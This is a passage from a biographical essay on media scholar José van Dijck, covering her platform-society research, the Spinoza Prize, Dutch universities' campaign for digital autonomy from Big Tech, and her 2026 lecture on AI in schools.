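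The committee saw more danger in funding. Researchers who depend on project grants may avoid risky subjects, and a client may interfere with the results. Van Dijck did influence this part of the advice, though indirectly. When describing the pressure on research budgets, the committee cited her essay with Van Saarloos and attributed its finding to "the KNAW".

The committee defined self-censorship as refraining, consciously or not, from asking a question or publishing a result because society or politicians might find it undesirable. The evidence is the weak point, because people who censor themselves leave few traces and the committee relied on laws, codes of conduct and earlier reports, not on a survey of researchers. It did discuss the criminologist Wouter Buikhuisen, who had to give up research into the biology of crime after a fierce public debate in the late 1970s, and suggested that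 such work would probably be acceptable now.

In *Vrijheid van wetenschap* (2018), Carel Stolker, the rector of Leiden University, found the advice too cautious. Schrijver had remarked in a newspaper that universities had both left-wing political scientists and right-wing business economists. Stolker objected that this was little help if a whole discipline leaned one way, especially in fields such as law, where scholars also ask what would be better. He mentioned a Leiden colleague, Afshin Ellian, who had lived with bodyguards for some fifteen years and whose group worked behind bulletproof glass.

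The new minister, Ingrid van Engelshoven, was happier with it. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Tweede Kamer, 2018), she called the main finding a compliment to science and promised extra investment in its base, partly to make room for research without a set theme. Not all MPs accepted the finding. On 13 June, twelve days after Van Dijck had handed over the presidency to Van Saarloos, Beertema told parliament in a motion, *Motie van het lid Beertema* (2018), that political bias had been limiting academic freedom for decades, and named Buikhuisen as an early case. The Academy published further reports on the subject in 2021 and 2025.

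## Utrecht: platforms, public values and AI, 2017 to the present

When Van Dijck took up her chair in January 2017, Utrecht University announced that she would mainly study the digital society and media culture at its Faculty of Humanities. Since *The Culture of Connectivity*, she has shifted her focus from individual sites to the institutions that depend on them, and increasingly to universities.

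### How platforms work

In *The Platform Society* (2018), Van Dijck, Poell and De Waal ask how platforms work and how they could serve the public good. Bye (2020), in a review with the same title, points out that they begin with terms already in use, such as "the sharing economy" and "the gig economy". Those terms describe new kinds of business, but Van Dijck and her co-authors wanted one for a whole society whose social and economic traffic runs largely through platforms.

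They use three mechanisms to explain platforms. Through datafication, a platform records things that nobody used to measure, such as how long someone looks at a photograph. Through commodification, it puts a price on those data and on people's attention, spare rooms and working hours. Through selection, it determines what and whom a user sees. Platforms use clicks and ratings to make many choices that editors, doctors and teachers used to make on professional grounds, and outsiders can seldom inspect the algorithms involved.

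ClassDojo, an app that teachers use to reward pupils and keep in touch with parents, combines all three. Van Dijck discussed it in class, in her newspaper column and in *Spinoza winner José van Dijck researches digital media*, a 2021 interview with DUB, Utrecht University's news site. A primary school teacher had written on her blog that she was giving up the app. Her pupils could earn hearts, pats on the back and stars, and had begun competing to see who got the most.

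ClassDojo turns teachers' praise of pupils into a record that others can count and compare, which is datafication. The app also comes with a list of behaviours to reward, such as teamwork. Teachers can change the list, but it still suggests what good behaviour is and which children show the most of it, which is a form of selection. Commodification is less visible because teachers pay nothing. Investors funded the company for years, and it later began selling extra features to parents, many of whom had joined because their child's school used the app.

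Van Dijck also told DUB that the app passed school results and information about behaviour to "some data company". She didn't name the company, and ClassDojo has long said that it does not sell pupils' data. Her argument doesn't depend on a sale, because a school that wants to know who can see a child's record still has to read a privacy policy that the company can rewrite. In her view, schools don't always have to drop such apps. Sometimes a better privacy policy is enough, she said, or teachers can use the app in ways its makers didn't intend.

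### What platforms displace

*The Platform Society* covers four sectors, which YourStory's *Rise of the platform society* (2019) lists as news, urban transport, health and education. The argument is similar in each. A platform enters as a go-between that owns no newspapers, taxis or schools, so the sector's rules seem not to apply to it. Once enough people use it, the sector's institutions have to use it too, on its terms. Decisions about public values, such as privacy, safety or equal access, then pass from publicly accountable bodies to a company that answers to its shareholders.

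Newspapers that published through Facebook's Instant Articles, for example, gained readers but let Facebook decide which articles people saw. Facebook closed the service in 2023. In health, one of the cases is 23andMe, which sold cheap genetic tests and used its customers' data for medical research. When the company went bankrupt in 2025, the assets for sale included the genetic data of millions of people.

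Van Dijck, Poell and De Waal distinguish platforms that serve one sector, such as Uber, from the "infrastructural" platforms on which the others run. These are the app stores, search engines, cloud servers and log-in systems of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Although a city can ban Uber, even a government can hardly avoid the app stores. Utrecht University noted that during the pandemic, Dutch iPhone users had to download CoronaCheck, the state's corona passport, from Apple's app store.

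Individuals cannot easily opt out either. Van Dijck has never had a Facebook account, but she told DUB that she used WhatsApp, which Facebook owns. She had tried to move her family to Signal, a messaging service with a stricter privacy policy, but nobody saw the need.

Five years after the book came out, Finger wrote in *Digital Governance Book Review* that its analysis of platforms was still among the best available. The book's account of public values is easier to criticize. The claim that platforms displace these values assumes that older institutions upheld them. In many cities, taxis were expensive and hard to find before Uber, and a passenger could reasonably think that Uber had improved access. Public values also conflict. A messaging service that cannot read its users' messages protects their privacy but makes police work harder, and calling both privacy and security "public values"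 does not settle which should come first.

Van Dijck, van Es and colleagues (2025) write in the introduction to the edited book *Governing the Digital Society* that nobody can buy public values "off the shelf" and build them into a technology. They say that values such as fairness and efficiency can clash, and want governments, companies and citizens to negotiate the balance, often within a single sector or institution.

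In a chapter of the same book, Mathilde Sanders and Van Dijck apply this to social networks. Many people who left Facebook or X went to Mastodon or Bluesky, which are decentralised, meaning no single company is supposed to control the whole network. Sanders and Van Dijck argue that a network's software, servers, moderation, ownership and business model can each be more or less centralised, and that a mixture may protect more values than either extreme. They propose a method for weighing the trade-offs.

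This is more convincing than a list of values, but it doesn't address the difference in power between governments and technology companies. Van Dijck and her co-editors themselves write that most governments, though not China's, can no longer direct technology alone, because they rely on hardware and software from a few companies. Those companies may therefore get whatever they want in negotiations.

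### The Spinoza Prize and a research programme

Van Dijck received the Spinoza Prize in 2021. When Marcel Levi, the head of NWO, phoned her about it, she expected a request to join another committee and had resolved to say no for once. According to Utrecht University, the selection committee said that her insights helped people understand the social impact of new media and opened up the discussion of public values. It also stressed her influence outside the university, including her advice to politicians on corona apps and the future of the Dutch media.

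She wanted to spend much of the 2.5 million euros on young researchers for Governing the Digital Society, a two-year-old Utrecht research programme that she co-led. By the programme's own count, it brought together forty to fifty researchers over four years, from fields including law, information science, philosophy and public management. With the Utrecht Data School, they had developed an Ethical Data Assistant, which helps governments answer ethical questions about data projects. She also meant to support PublicSpaces, a coalition of public media and cultural organisations that wanted to reach their audiences without depending on large technology companies.

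The clearest result of the prize is the edited book *Governing the Digital Society* (2025), which shares the programme's name and is free to download. Van Dijck, van Es and colleagues credit the prize with making the book possible. They use "governing" to mean both how technologies steer people and how people should steer technologies.

Two of the chapters on AI address the second sense. Fabian Ferrari sets three conditions for democratic oversight of generative AI. Researchers must be able to observe a system, the public must be able to inspect it, and it must be technically possible to modify it. Lisanne Hummel doubts that the European Union's AI Act will remain useful in the long term. The act sets requirements for AI in high-risk sectors, and she argues that this overlooks the earlier stages, where a few American companies control the conditions for developing AI. Van Dijck's writing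 on AI has since moved closer to Hummel's position.

She has honorary doctorates from Lund (2019), Oslo (2024) and Hasselt in Belgium (2026). The University of Oslo cited her work on the power of global platforms and how to regulate them. She also holds the C. Edwin Baker Award, a career award from the International Communication Association (ICA). Utrecht University gives the name incorrectly as "C. Edward Baker"; the correct name appears in the ICA's call for nominations, *Baker Award for the Advancement of Scholarship on Media, Markets and Democracy* (2025).

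### "Almost a Microsoft university"

In December 2019 Van Dijck and the rectors of the Dutch universities signed a letter in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* warning that digitisation threatened the universities. In the English version, *Open letter of Dutch vice chancellors digitisation threatens our universities* (Maex, van Dijck and Prins, 2020), they called on public organisations to set joint conditions for using commercial platforms. A few months later the pandemic forced teaching online, and universities bought what was ready to use. By 2023 almost three quarters of them had moved to the cloud services of American companies.

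In April 2025 Van Dijck and Albert Meijer, a Utrecht professor of public management, tried again with the *Open letter to the Executive University Board* of Utrecht University, which they adapted from a petition at Radboud University in Nijmegen. They asked the board to make it official policy that within three years universities would no longer be mere consumers of Big Tech services. They warned that an American government could cut off access and that American law could force Microsoft to hand over data even from servers in Europe. They also thought universities were losing the skill to run their own systems. As first steps they suggested a university mail server and trials with Nextcloud, an open-source alternative to commercial cloud storage.

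A national letter followed on 8 May, when van Dijck, Meijer and colleagues (2025) addressed *Open brief over digitale autonomie van Nederlandse universiteiten* ("Open letter on the digital autonomy of Dutch universities") to the boards of all the universities, as well as the Academy, NWO and SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research. Van Dijck and Meijer (2025), in *Towards a collective digital autonomy for Dutch universities*, count nearly 500 signatures under the Utrecht letter. Van Dijck has elsewhere spoken of more than 2,500 staff, which probably refers to the national letter. Computer Weekly's *Dutch universities call for reduced dependence on Big Tech* reports thousands of signatures for the national letter and quotes her remark that Utrecht had "almost become a Microsoft university".

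She told the magazine that the campaign was for digital autonomy, not against Big Tech. Van Dijck and Meijer define digital autonomy as the ability to make one's own choices in the digital domain. For a university this means deciding how its systems work, where its data are, who can see them and at what cost. They prefer "autonomy" to "sovereignty", which they reserve for states. They call this autonomy "collective" because no university can achieve it alone, and accept that each may have to give up some freedom so that all can bargain together.

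Universities had good reasons to outsource. Microsoft can spend far more on security than any of them, which is why TU Delft moved its e-mail to Microsoft. Van Dijck and Meijer admit that universities cannot develop such complex systems alone and that staff may find the alternatives less convenient.

Their most alarming example is that Microsoft discontinued the International Criminal Court's e-mail service under American pressure. This also needs qualification, because press reports in May 2025 concerned only the e-mail account of the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and Microsoft denied having cut off the court. But the court then decided to replace Microsoft's software with an open-source system from a German public organisation, so its managers evidently took the risk seriously.

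The campaign has had more effect than the 2019 letter. Utrecht's board agreed to act, and in January 2026 a committee of Universities of the Netherlands (UNL), the universities' association, began work on a joint strategy. In June 2026 the universities and the government signed a letter of intent to cooperate. According to Cursor's *Universities and government join forces on digital autonomy*, Van Dijck warned at the signing that the change would be expensive, require many more IT staff and make systems harder to use, though she still thought it necessary.

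### The Kohnstamm Lecture

Van Dijck extended the argument to schools on 27 March 2026 in the Kohnstamm Lecture, an annual Amsterdam lecture on education. *Digitale autonomie en het onderwijs in tijden van AI en Big Tech* ("Digital autonomy and education in times of AI and Big Tech") (Van Dijck, 2026) starts with a letter to a newspaper from Charlotte, a fourteen-year-old who was tired of flawless, lifeless essays by ChatGPT and wanted AI banned for everyone under eighteen.

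One of the four kinds of autonomy Van Dijck discusses is individual autonomy, which for a pupil means learning to find and weigh information, form a judgement and turn knowledge into ideas. This requires making mistakes and starting again, which a chatbot lets pupils skip. She recommends teaching pupils both to use AI critically and to learn without it, and wants schools to be clear about the purpose whenever they use it.

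Professional autonomy means that the teacher's judgement guides the lesson. One teacher asked his class to review a performance, and a pupil uploaded a video of it to ChatGPT and had it write the review. The teacher concluded that he was now marking how well pupils handled AI. Since software can also mark the work, Van Dijck asks what is left for the teacher to do. She wants teachers to have room to experiment and to discuss the effects with each other. She also calls for independent research into what works in class, because she finds that educational software companies barely substantiate their claims.

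Institutional autonomy is a school's control over its core tasks and curriculum. Van Dijck discusses the example of vocational schools, where an IT teacher had told her his students were increasingly training to be "Microsoft service technicians". She advises schools not to depend on one supplier and to buy AI tools jointly, under conditions they set themselves. She also tells them not to follow the industry's predictions that jobs will vanish, since similar warnings about calculators and computers seldom came true. That record is a weak guide, because AI can now do most of a programmer's work, which a calculator could not.

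Infrastructural autonomy is control over the underlying systems. Van Dijck describes how California State University, a public university, gives ChatGPT accounts to its almost half a million students and thereby supplies a company with future customers, data and unpaid help in improving its product. In the Netherlands, students mostly use private accounts, which the university cannot see. Van Dijck wants schools and universities to base their systems on public values and to invest in alternatives, partly to keep technical talent from leaving for technology companies.

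She takes a middle position on the ban itself. She finds Charlotte's wish understandable and the danger of losing skills real, but pupils will meet chatbots outside school, and preparing them for that is also the school's job. She says there are countless options between banning and embracing. Her lecture offers little guidance on choosing among them by age, although a ban for ten-year-olds is a very different proposal from one for seventeen-year-olds. In a note she mentions the computer scientist Felienne Hermans, who would keep all devices out of class until pupils are at least twelve.

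Van Dijck also claims that schools and individuals cannot be autonomous without infrastructural autonomy. This is persuasive for data and the choice of suppliers, but less so for learning. She welcomes the University of Amsterdam's own chatbot as an alternative to ChatGPT, but a student can get an essay from either one just as easily.

### From "unfeasible" to a public stack

In 2021 Van Dijck told DUB that building a new European ecosystem of platforms was "unfeasible" because Europe was too far behind the United States. She said Europe's strength was regulation, citing the EU's privacy law, to which American companies had adapted. In the 2026 lecture she describes the lack of a public alternative as a fundamental problem. She calls for a public stack, a set of digital services, from cloud storage to chatbots and teaching software, based on public rather than commercial values. Universities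 would help develop it, ideally with support from other public sectors, the Dutch government and the EU.

She has changed her mind, though less than the two statements suggest. In 2021 she was answering a question about new platforms to rival the American ones, and that same year she hoped to help build open-source tools with PublicSpaces. In 2026 she points to the Amsterdam chatbot, a Dutch language model called GPT-NL that SURF is building with two public research institutes, and a planned facility in Groningen for training AI models. She calls these small steps and treats a "Eurostack" for the whole continent as a distant ideal.

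Her view of regulation has changed more. Hasselt University's *Digital sovereignty for Europe?*, the announcement of her public lecture there on 27 May 2026, criticizes Europe for concentrating on regulation instead of building alternatives. Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 made that criticism more urgent but probably did not cause it. The announcement gives "ChatGPT, Bard" as examples of new technology, and Google dropped the name Bard in February 2024, so the text is probably older than the lecture. A public stack may not have become more feasible since 2021, because the companies have invested enormous sums in AI, as Van Dijck and Meijer acknowledge, and a university can replace a mail server much more easily than a leading language model.

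Van Dijck still holds her Utrecht chair. The biographical note to the 2026 lecture also lists her as chair of the foundation behind the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* and a member of the Rijksmuseum's supervisory board. She previously served on the boards of the broadcaster VPRO, the science museum NEMO and Lux et Libertas, a foundation connected with the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad*.
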